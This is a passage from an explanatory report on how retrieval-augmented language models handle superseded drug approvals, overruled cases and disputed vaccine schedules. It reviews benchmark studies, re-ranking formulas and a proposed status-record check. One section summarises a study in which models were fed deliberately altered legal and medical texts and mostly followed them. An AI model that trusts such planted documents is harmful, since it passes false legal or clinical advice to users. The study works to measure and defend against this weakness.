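| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 points | 30 points | 28 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 points | 94 points | 100 points |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly for only six and seven of the 50 reversals. With an explicit end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched for all 50, while Llama-3.1-70B switched for 47 or 50, depending on the format.

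The poor results with dates alone don't necessarily mean that the models reason badly about time. A document from 2020 may still apply in 2026, so its date doesn't show whether it is current. To switch correctly, a model would have to remember when the advice changed, and models often lack that kind of knowledge. With an explicit end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

Experiments on the large models' internal workings support this explanation. The researchers copied the part of the network's state that represented the earlier answering date into a run with the later one. This transferred almost all of the preference for the old answer, while copying the state for the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the same components were active when the models compared ordinary numbers with a threshold. These experiments used only 20 questions per model, chosen because the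 model switched correctly on them.

When an authority has set an end date for a drug's approval or a statute, a retrieval system should therefore supply it, for example from a status record. For tazemetostat, the label should read "FDA approval, 2020, withdrawn on 22 June 2026" rather than "FDA notice, 2020", which doesn't show whether the drug is still approved. The smaller models remained unreliable even when given end dates, so a hospital that runs one on its own computers can't assume end dates will solve the problem.

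### Ranking newer documents higher

Software can also try to keep outdated documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that takes the first results of a search and puts them in a new order. It scored each document as:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the document explicitly states that it replaces something and 0 otherwise.

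Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of a withdrawn drug. An approval notice from 2020 matches the question better than a withdrawal alert from 2026, but the re-ranker puts the alert first because it is newer. If a website redesign changes the notice's date to 2026, the re-ranker puts the notice first.

| Document (invented figures) | Similarity | Score with the right dates | Score if both are dated 2026 |
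|---|---|---|---|
| Approval notice | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.925 |
| Withdrawal alert | 0.60 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The researchers tested this formula on collections with one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, it reduced poisoning in all four comparisons.

| Field and model | Dense retrieval | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
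| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The reductions range from 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and only the smallest could easily have been due to chance. But more than half of the answers were still wrong. These error rates appear to cover all the questions, so they may include questions the models would have got wrong without any document.

When the documents had no dates, the benefit shrank to between one and four points in three comparisons, and results were slightly worse in the fourth. The re-ranker never put the current document first when the dates were wrong, so it did worse than ordinary dense retrieval.

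A web page can be hard to date accurately because it can have several dates. The French regulator's 2021 page on tazemetostat now carries the withdrawal notice, so a program that used the original date would rank the page as old. A repackager's drug label can have the opposite problem, with a recent date and old warnings. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) sorts equally relevant documents by date and uses a separate formula for questions about the past. It acknowledges that the latest document gives the current fact only if the indexed date is the date of the fact itself.

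Search still makes many mistakes even when it filters by the correct dates. *TimelyRAG* (2026) tested several methods on collections of overlapping documents that change over time. With dates added to the question, keyword search scored 0.15 on one retrieval measure. It scored only 0.33 when it filtered by the correct dates, which a real system wouldn't know in advance.

### Contradictory research on Australian medicines

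In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when retrieved documents disagree with each other. They took six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, and their reference answers, from patient leaflets published by Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA. Instead of the leaflets, the models received abstracts of medical papers from 1975 to 2025, so the contradictions were in published research, not in the regulator's advice.

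For each question, the software supplied five abstracts. It chose either those most similar to the question, with some preference for recent and varied ones, or those that contradicted the other abstracts most or least. The researchers then scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the leaflet.

The paper reports that contradictory abstracts reduced this overlap by 18.2% on average, but the scores in its table show a fall of about 13%, from 0.131 to 0.114. The least contradictory abstracts, which hardly contradicted one another, still scored only 0.118. That accounts for about three quarters of the fall, probably because these abstracts were less relevant to the question. Contradiction itself therefore had a small effect.

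Word overlap is also a poor measure of accuracy here, because an answer based on research abstracts can be correct even if it shares few words with a leaflet written for patients. When two studies disagree, the newer one doesn't necessarily supersede the older. The results are a weak guide to what happens when a regulator changes its advice.

The five models were Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon3-7B, Med-LLaMA3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. All are small or old by the standards of December 2026, and no results on this test seem to have been published for newer models.

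### Altered laws and medical texts

Models may trust a document more if it looks official. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, ACL 2026) compares how models use legal and medical texts. The team had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. For medicine, they used questions in the style of US licensing exams.

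The models answered questions with no document, with an accurate one, and with one that Gemini 3 Flash had altered to mislead them. An altered law might have a different effective date or apply in a different place. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. Each legal question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Law: none | Law: accurate | Law: altered | Medicine: none | Medicine: accurate | Medicine: altered |
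|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
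| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 11.0% |

Accurate documents helped far more in law than in medicine, where the models already answered most questions correctly without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the effect of a repeal 98.8% of the time when it was given both laws, which is encouraging for retrieval as long as the search finds both.

Molfetta and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that models are especially vulnerable to misleading authority in law. With altered texts, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law, and Gemini did badly in both. Only the two GPT-OSS models did much better in medicine, and the team used the smaller one to illustrate the difference between the fields.

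A low score on altered laws is also less serious than it looks, because the team designed the legal questions so that a reader would need the source documents to answer them. If someone changes a date in the only copy of a law that a model has, the model may be unable to detect the change. The text of a superseded law, by contrast, is genuine, and another document records that the law no longer applies. The study therefore measures how strongly models rely on the documents they receive, not how often they would follow a repealed law. None of the models tested is among the leading ones of December 2026, and there seem to be no published results for newer models on the same questions.

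### Whether better search solves the problem

The search, rather than the model, may be at fault in all these results. Ahmed's models followed current documents almost every time, so a search that reliably found the current document would prevent most errors. Ordinary medical retrieval leaves room for improvement. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely factual fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it.

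Kim's team then reworded the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, which improved average accuracy over ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested on medical exam questions. The two strongest models still did no better than without retrieval. But exam questions seldom depend on recent changes, so this doesn't show that strong models can give a drug's current status without search.

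Models need search to answer questions about recently changed facts reliably. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after mid-February 2026, including 62 from FDA drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23% of the open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with it.

A correct search result helps only if the model reads it. Luna answered from the short extracts on the results page 54% of the time, without opening any pages. In tests of Luna and six open-weight configurations with identical search results, 6.4% of answers based on extracts alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. Harder questions could explain some of this difference, but a further experiment suggests that reading the page matters. When Gemma 4 had to find the right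 page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It endorsed none of the claims when the page was already in the prompt.

Most of the severe failures were on questions about sport, where the answer is usually in the first line of a page. Drug labels are longer and harder to interpret, so a model may still answer incorrectly after opening one.

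In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate search failures from reading failures. They gave models 144 questions on subjects such as sport, finance and politics. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. For each wrong answer, the team checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then reran the model with that evidence alone and again with other documents added. The most common fault was distraction, in which the model answered correctly from the evidence alone but wrongly with the other documents added.

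The team then tested three models on fixed sets of pages that always included the right one.

| Pages supplied with the right one | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| The same, plus false pages and old pages with new dates | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |

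Outdated pages lowered the models' accuracy by only six to eight percentage points, far less than in Ahmed's study. This is probably mainly because Hu's models also had the current page and could compare the two. Dates helped them do so. When the researchers swapped the pages' dates without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. A date seems more useful for choosing between two documents than for judging whether a single document still applies. With 144 questions, though, a six-point fall means only about nine fewer correct answers.

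Pages that answer a slightly different question are especially risky when a model looks up a drug's status, because the newest page may concern another country. A model could mistake a recent Health Canada page on avacopan for an update to the UK regulator's notice, although the two countries have set different final dates for existing patients. Sorting by date would make that mistake more likely.

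Asking models to judge each page before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the hardest set in the table from 43% to 58%, but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 35% to 20%. Even a model that notices the right information may not act on it, as Osama and colleagues found with GPT-5.3 and rofecoxib. Search tools also had mixed effects on GPT-5's answers in TempoMed-Bench.

Better search would prevent many outdated answers, especially if it returned the current document alongside the old one and the model read both. But it can't return a notice that hasn't been published. Between Ipsen's announcement in March 2026 and the FDA's alert in May, a search limited to the FDA's website would probably have found the approval of tazemetostat and nothing contradicting it.

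## Checking a dated status record before answering

A search returns documents, and the model has to work out from them whether a drug is still approved or a case is still binding. Software could instead look the item up in a table of status records, which are structured entries that give each item's regulatory status and the authority, place, uses and dates that status applies to. Ordinary code can then compare the dates, so the model doesn't have to remember when anything changed.

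### The fields of a status record

Here are two examples, with invented times for the last check.

| Field | Tazemetostat, US | Avacopan, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | RxNorm code, linked to the name Tazverik | NHS drug code, linked to the names Tavneos and Avacopan Vifor |
| Status | Approval withdrawn | Existing treatment may continue |
| Authority | FDA | MHRA |
| Jurisdiction | US | UK |
| Scope | All uses | Patients who started before 1 September 2026 |
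| Validity interval | From 22 June 2026, with no end date | 1 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 |
| Replacement | None | Planned revocation of the authorisation |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026, 06:00 | 5 December 2026, 06:00 |

Most drugs need several records. Avacopan has another record for new patients in the UK, who can't start it, and others for the EU and Canada. Tazemetostat's old record, which lists it as an approved lymphoma treatment, is kept but now has an end date and a link to the record that replaced it.

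Tazemetostat also needs a record for Ipsen's decision to stop supplying it on 9 March 2026. For the next fifteen weeks, the FDA record alone would have listed the drug as approved. Software that helps doctors prescribe should therefore check both approval and availability.

### When a change took effect and when the system recorded it

Suppose a hospital's system first recorded the withdrawal of tazemetostat on 12 May 2026, when news of the FDA's alert appeared. The change had taken effect 64 days earlier. Database designers call the date on which a change takes effect its valid time and the date on which the database records it its transaction time. A table that stores both might look like this:

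| When US pharmacies could get the drug | Row added | Row retired |
|---|---|---|
| From 2020, with no end date | 2020 | 12 May 2026 |
| From 2020 to 9 March 2026 | 12 May 2026 | Still current |

A doctor who asked about the drug on 20 April would have got an answer based on the upper row, which still showed it as available. If a patient was harmed, investigators would need the lower row to see that the drug had already left the market, and the upper row to see what the system had on record when it answered. If the software had just added an end date to the old row, it would have erased the evidence that the system still listed the drug as available on 20 April.

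Storing both dates also lets a hospital measure its delays, on which there is little public data. Some delays will be negative because authorities often announce changes before they take effect, as the FDA did with its twelve-digit drug codes.

### The check, step by step

The software runs the check on a draft answer before the user sees it. Checking only the question would miss too much, because a doctor might name no drug when asking what to offer a patient whose follicular lymphoma has returned twice.

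1. List every drug, statute, case and official recommendation in the draft, along with the use the draft proposes for it. Note the place and date the question concerns.
2. Match each item to an identifier. If there is no match, or more than one, treat its status as unconfirmed.
3. Find the records for that identifier, place and use that apply on the date in question.
4. If nobody has checked a record recently enough, check its source again. If that fails, treat the status as unconfirmed.
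5. Answer, warn, withhold the advice, or tell the user that the system could not confirm the status.
6. If the draft changes, run the check again, because the new version may name other drugs or cases.

For the third step, a record applies if:

start date ≤ date in question < end date

The fifth step depends on what the records show.

| Result of the lookup | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The status allows the advice | Answer and give the date of the last check | Pembrolizumab for a cancer it is still approved to treat |
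| The status allows it with conditions, or authorities disagree | Answer with a warning | Avacopan for an existing UK patient |
| The status rules it out | Withhold the advice and explain why | Tazemetostat for a new US patient |
| There is no clear match or no recent check | Say that the status is unconfirmed | A drug name that matches nothing |

An AI system that doesn't recommend a drug should still be able to mention it. A doctor whose patient still takes tazemetostat needs to read that its maker withdrew it.

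Too many notices about unconfirmed status would have the same effect as too many alerts. If an answer names n items, and the software fails to confirm each one with probability u, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one notice is:

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

With eight drugs in an answer and a 3% failure rate for each drug, 22% of answers would carry a notice. To bring that below 5%, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.6%.

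### How the check can fail

The software can miss a drug or case that a draft relies on without naming it. A draft might recommend "an EZH2 inhibitor", the class that includes tazemetostat, or apply the undue burden test without mentioning *Casey*. The list of names therefore has to include drug classes and legal doctrines as well as brand names and case names.

Deciding which names belong together also takes judgement. The FDA's databases list boxed warnings by product rather than by drug, so Bindel and Seifert (2026) compiled a list by drug in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*. They downloaded the labels in December 2025 and reduced them by hand to 626 drugs in 250 classes. They merged similar names, so several botulinum toxin products became the single entry "botulinum toxin".

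Merging works well for counting warnings, but in a status table it could apply one product's restriction to another. Bindel and Seifert also left out any drug for which a search of product names and boxed warnings found nothing. That is reasonable for a research list that people check by hand, but in an automatic lookup, a misspelled name would also return nothing, and the software would wrongly report that the drug had no warning.

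When a feed stalls, as the FDA's did in April 2025, every record can still look current because each daily query updates the time of the last check. The software should therefore also store the date of the source's latest entry and raise an alert when the source has gone unusually long without a new one.

When a notice has a future effective date, software can act on it too early or too late. Software that applied every new notice at once would have stopped avacopan for existing UK patients months too early. Software that checked only a drug's status on the current day could approve a 12-week supply on 15 December 2026, although the supply would last until 9 March 2027, eight days after the MHRA plans to revoke the authorisation. The check should therefore cover the whole treatment period.

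A change to one use is easy to miss if the table has only one row per drug. Even with a row for each use, a draft that recommends pembrolizumab for "lung cancer" doesn't specify whether the cancer is small cell, the type for which the drug lost its approval. The software should ask for the type or give a warning.

### A daily test with a withdrawn drug

Suppose a database publisher changes its code for tazemetostat, but a hospital's software keeps searching for the old code and finds nothing. If a programmer has mistakenly set the software to answer when a search returns no results, doctors will get recommendations for tazemetostat with no warning.

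A daily test would reveal the fault by the next morning. At six o'clock, a program submits a fixed draft that recommends tazemetostat for a new US patient with follicular lymphoma. The software should withhold the advice. If it does anything else, the program alerts a pharmacist and marks every drug's status as unconfirmed until someone has found the fault. The draft is fixed because a model writing a new one each day might not mention the drug.

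This test can miss failures. The record for tazemetostat will stay in the table even if no new records arrive, so a hospital should also test an approved drug and an invented one. Each night, the hospital switches the invented drug between approved and withdrawn by adding a notice to its incoming updates.

| Fault | Caught by the withdrawn drug | Caught by the approved drug | Caught by the invented drug |
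|---|---|---|---|
| A failed lookup counts as approval | Yes | No | Within two days |
| The software flags every drug | No | Yes | Within two days |
| The hospital stops loading updates | No | No | Within two days |
| The regulator stops publishing | No | No | No |

Only an alarm for unusual silence, or a person who notices it, would catch the last fault.

Some faults affect only a few drugs. If 2% of lookups fail, a test with one randomly chosen withdrawn drug has a 2% chance of finding the problem. With 50 drugs the chance is 64%, and with 150 it is 95%. A hospital could test a different 50 each day.

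### Tested parts and proposals

Researchers have tested several parts of this design separately. In Ahmed's experiment, explicit end dates helped two large models stop following outdated documents. Bacellar's second lookup, which like this design starts by identifying the drug or case, improved searches for superseding documents. Hospitals have long looked up drugs by code. A researcher found the missing amiodarone alerts by trying the rule on test patients.

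Osama and colleagues came closest to testing the whole check. They added a web search for each drug's status, which reduced errors, but many of the questions offered no safe drug to choose.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the complete check, from the draft answer to the final response. The choice between the four responses and the daily test that asks a chatbot about a withdrawn drug are both proposals. A good trial would count missed and false warnings and include drugs whose status changed after the model's training.

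### Why one flag is not enough for *Chevron*

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency rule that let states treat a whole factory as one "stationary source" of pollution. The Clean Air Act required a permit for new or modified sources. Under the rule, a company could replace a piece of equipment without that permit if the factory's total emissions didn't rise significantly.

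The Court upheld the rule using a two-step method. Judges first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if they would have read the law differently. Courts used this method, known as *Chevron* deference, for 40 years.

On 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still consider an agency's views, and Congress can still give an agency discretion. But the Court said that earlier holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the Clean Air Act holding in *Chevron* itself, still count as precedent. A court can't discard a holding merely because the case relied on *Chevron*.

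A red flag on *Chevron* is correct for a lawyer who wants a judge to defer to an agency, but misleading for one who asks whether the 1984 holding on factories still stands. Keeping separate status records for the deference rule and the factory holding avoids this problem.

| Legal point | Status | Validity interval |
|---|---|---|
| Courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute | Overruled by *Loper Bright* | 25 June 1984 to 28 June 2024 |
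| The agency could lawfully treat a factory as one source under the Clean Air Act provision in *Chevron* | Still a precedent | From 25 June 1984 |
| Holdings in other cases that used *Chevron* to uphold a particular agency action | Still precedents unless something else has changed their status | From the date of each decision |

The last row needs a narrow scope. In 2016, the federal appeals court in Washington relied on *Chevron* to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat traffic equally. When the commission issued new rules in 2024, another appeals court read the statute without deferring to the commission and struck down the new rules in January 2025, despite the 2016 decision.

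The right date to look up also depends on the kind of law. Old statutes often govern old events, but the Supreme Court generally applies its new rulings to all cases still open, so a federal judge reviewing a 2019 regulation in 2025 can't use *Chevron* deference. Software that always used the date of the events would choose the wrong record here. *Loper Bright* concerns federal courts and agencies, so it doesn't stop state courts from deferring to their own state's agencies.

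Somebody would have to divide each opinion into points like these, and citators already make mistakes when they label whole cases. A publisher could start by dividing the most-cited overruled decisions and mark the rest as "overruled on at least one point", which would prompt the lawyer to read further.

### When authorities differ or reverse themselves

Most disagreements between countries' records can be handled with just a jurisdiction field, since each record can be correct for its own country. If the patient's location is unknown, the software should ask for it or give the status for each likely country. A safety withdrawal abroad may still warrant a warning, since it can be an early sign of a risk that the user's regulator hasn't yet acted on.

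The FDA's removal of warnings from menopausal hormone therapy is a reversal by a single authority. A record that read only "boxed warning removed" would be wrong because the products got their new labels at different times, and because the agency kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for products that contain oestrogen alone and act throughout the body.

Each product therefore needs a record for each risk in its boxed warning. If the FDA removed a risk, the end date in its record should be the date of the new label. Until that date, the software should report both the existing label and the FDA's announcement. The time of the last check also matters. For example, Bindel and Seifert's list came out on 16 March 2026 but used labels from December 2025, before the FDA had approved some of the new ones.

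The old records remain useful after the labels change. A woman who stopped treatment because of the breast cancer warning may ask why her doctor now says something different. A dated record lets the system explain that the label changed, instead of implying that she or her earlier doctor misread the old one.

### The dispute over childhood vaccines

The status of the US childhood vaccine schedule is much harder to record because a court has suspended part of what the government decided. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, votes on recommendations, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt them. Many federal and state laws refer to the resulting recommendations.

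In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 ACIP members and began appointing new ones. The new committee changed several recommendations. On 5 January 2026, the CDC cut the childhood schedule without consulting the committee. Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule* reports a cut from 18 diseases to 11, while CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports 17 immunisations before the cut.

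On 16 March, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and every committee vote after 11 June 2025. He found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

The order left the CDC's May 2025 COVID-19 changes in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026), even though the lawsuit began as a challenge to Kennedy's order that month on COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2026). As of late July, the status of some of the disputed vaccines was as follows.

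| Vaccine or antibody | Change in 2025 | Federal position after the court order |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B for newborns | From routine to an individual decision, unless the mother tested positive | Routine again |
| Combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine | The committee recommended against it | The earlier recommendation is back |
| COVID-19 for children | From routine to an individual decision in May | The May change remains |
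| Nirsevimab, an antibody against the respiratory virus RSV | None | Recommended |
| Clesrovimab, a newer RSV antibody | Newly recommended in June | Unclear, because the court suspended the vote |

The entry for clesrovimab matters because the drug's federal status could affect insurance cover. The software should report that the status is unclear and explain why, rather than guess whether the drug is recommended.

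Sources describe even the restored schedule differently. *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order*, a notice from the hospital association MHA, identifies it as the version of 2 July 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes it in one publication as mostly the January 2025 version, with the changes from April and May, and in another, *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*, refers to the version as of May 2025. These descriptions probably refer to essentially the same recommendations, but software that compared only the dates would find three versions.

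The official pages don't make clear to a search tool which schedule is current. A copy of the CDC's schedule page stored on 24 May 2026 includes the hepatitis B dose at birth but has no version date and doesn't mention the court order. A search could equally return HHS's *CDC Childhood Immunization Recommendations* (2026), a fact sheet from 5 January that presents the suspended schedule as the CDC's update. Only the fact sheet is clearly dated, so a program that prefers documents with dates might choose it over the current schedule.

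The court order still appears to be in force in December 2026. The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointments, so a win there would not by itself revive the January schedule. The appeals court heard arguments on 6 October. Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, a page that tracks the appeal, listed no decision as of 23 October, and no later ruling seems to have been reported. A system that relied on that page should give 23 October as the date of the last check and check the court's docket again before answering.

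ACIP has not met since the March ruling, and by early October it had cancelled two meetings. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported in September that decision-making had stopped. An alarm for unusual silence might go off here even though the feed was working, so a person would have to check whether the source had failed or the committee had made no decisions.

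Further changes are likely, and the government can still issue new recommendations without violating the order. Contemporary Pediatrics' *The unharmonious 2026 child and adolescent immunization schedule* (2026), a commentary critical of the government's policy, describes a presidential order of 10 August that calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots "once such products are domestically available". These shots aren't available in the US, and developing them would take years. The presidential order doesn't itself change the CDC's recommendation, and its condition has no date to put in a validity interval, so the record should keep the current status and note the possible change.

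The government also asked in August whether to add categories such as "recommended, but not during infancy". If the status field accepted only a fixed list of values, the software might record such a recommendation under the wrong one.

### Whose position to give

Suppose a parent asks whether a newborn should get the hepatitis B vaccine when the mother has tested negative. An AI system could follow the body with legal authority, report that authorities disagree, or weigh the evidence itself.

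An AI system that followed the CDC would have described the vaccine as an individual decision on 1 February 2026 and as routine on 1 April. The change came from a court ruling, not from new evidence about the vaccine. Following the CDC is still the easiest policy to check, because anyone can compare the answer with the official source. It also gives users the position that affects their legal rights and insurance. However, the system would also repeat a bad official decision in its advice.

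Which body has authority also depends on the question. Federal law ties some insurance cover to ACIP's recommendations, but states decide which vaccines schools require. Insurers can also promise more than the law requires. According to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), major insurers had committed to covering the older schedule until the end of 2026. The record needs a separate end date for that commitment, which expires in only weeks.

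Reporting the disagreement would have been more useful to the parent in February. *AAP's recommended childhood and adolescent immunization schedule for 2026* explains why the American Academy of Pediatrics, which once produced a joint schedule with the CDC, broke with the agency. At least 28 state health departments said they would follow the academy. A parent told only the CDC's position would not have known that their state and doctor might recommend something else.

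But a system can't report every objection to every rule. Its developer has to decide in advance whose objections count, such as those from national regulators, state health departments and the main professional bodies. Otherwise, a small group with a professional-looking website could make settled advice appear disputed. Reporting a conflict without explaining it also leaves the parent to resolve a question that experts dispute.

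A model that weighed the evidence itself could give good advice even when the responsible official body was wrong. It could explain how hepatitis B spreads, what the vaccine's trials found and how often tests miss an infected mother. Current models can do much of this well. But two systems may reach different conclusions, and a doctor can't check a judgement about evidence as easily as a date in a table. A model that began replacing official positions with its own could also do so for drug withdrawals, where an error might kill someone.

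The safest policy combines the three. The system would give the official status and its date first, then any disagreement from bodies on the developer's list, and then its own assessment of the evidence, clearly marked as such. In February, the parent would have learned that the CDC had stopped recommending the dose for all newborns, that the academy still recommended it, and what the evidence showed. For tazemetostat, the answer would be short, because nobody on the list was recommending that patients keep taking it.

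### Connections to live databases

AI models can already query some of the sources that such records would need. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to request data from outside software. In 2026, Thomson Reuters and the Free Law Project each announced that they had connected their legal databases to Anthropic's Claude (LawNext, 2026). The usefulness of the Thomson Reuters connection for checking a case's status depends largely on whether Claude receives warnings from the company's KeyCite service along with the opinions.

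On 25 August, Free Law Project also connected CourtListener to Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal. Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) describes how a law firm can have an AI agent check every citation in a brief or look for legal questions on which federal appeals courts disagree. The agent can also use CourtListener's citation search and alerts.

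The announcement doesn't mention a flag for overruled cases, and the project hasn't finished its own citator. An agent that looked up *Chevron* could confirm that the case exists and find *Loper Bright* among the thousands of opinions citing it. It would then have to read *Loper Bright* to learn which parts of *Chevron* survive. Until the citator is finished, alerts could help keep records current. Whenever a new Supreme Court opinion cited a case in the table, the software could mark that record as unconfirmed until a lawyer had read the opinion.

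In medicine, developers can connect a model to openFDA or DailyMed, but neither provides a complete record of a drug's status. DailyMed can supply a product's current label, but the label doesn't show whether another country has withdrawn the drug. openFDA's recall records may not include a withdrawal like Ipsen's. A developer would have to combine these sources with the FDA's withdrawal notices and manufacturers' announcements, and have a pharmacist settle any conflicts between them.

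## Getting the change into the advice

A model can receive the right document and still leave part of the change out of its answer. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (October 2026). They gave 14 models both an old recommendation and the evidence that had changed it, so the models didn't have to remember or find anything.

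### Recognising a change and applying all of it

The team started from the guideline collection behind TempoMed-Bench and used GPT-5 to extract 1,709 changes from 308 pairs of older and newer guidelines. They called the test ChronoEvo. For each change, the model received the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, both with their years, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged three things:

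- **Recognition:** the answer reflects the direction or meaning of the change.
- **Clinical correctness:** the answer is consistent with the current recommendation.
- **Full application:** the answer includes every clinically important part of the change, such as the dose, the patients it covers and the strength of the recommendation.

Suppose a new guideline halves a drug's dose and excludes patients with kidney disease. An answer that recommends the new dose for everyone omits the exclusion and could harm a patient with kidney disease.

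| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is 20 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some gap was inevitable because full application is a stricter test than recognition. The middle column matters more to patients. Sol, the best model tested, gave a clinically incorrect answer for about 144 of the 1,709 changes, even though the evidence was in its prompt. The prompt asked for a direct and concise answer, which may explain some of the omissions. Qwen3-4B, the model the team studied most closely, was less likely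 to apply a change in full when the new recommendation was long.

Two physicians checked 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 277 recognised the change, 238 were clinically correct and 156 applied the change in full. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect, but the other 83 were still consistent with the guideline. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient, counting 57% of the same answers as complete, compared with the physicians' 52%. The sample deliberately included extra cases of some difficult types of change, so its percentages don't describe the whole test.

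### Which changes leave old advice behind

Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers overall, but the rate depended on the type of change.

| Type of change | Number of changes | Answers that kept outdated content |
|---|---|---|
| Strength or certainty of the recommendation | 149 | 10.7% |
| Wider group of patients | 104 | 10.6% |
| Narrower group of patients | 65 | 9.2% |
| New recommendation | 541 | 3.0% |

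The rate in the last row is low partly because a new recommendation leaves little old advice for an answer to keep. The third row is based on only about six answers, but it covers the kind of change regulators make when they restrict a drug. An answer that keeps the old patient group could recommend the drug to the people the restriction protects.

When a guideline replaced one recommendation with another, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully applied only 41.1%. It did best when a guideline simply removed a recommendation, fully applying 72.0% of those changes. This is mildly encouraging, because removal is the closest match to a drug withdrawal. The differences in full application across all 12 types of change could have been due to chance, although the difference between replacements and removals probably wasn't.

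ChronoEvo also tested telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully applied the change barely rose, from 58.5% to 59.3%. The instruction helped the model drop old advice but did little to help it include all the new advice. A developer could instead have software list the parts of a change, such as the dose, patients and dates, and check the draft for each one, though ChronoEvo didn't test this.

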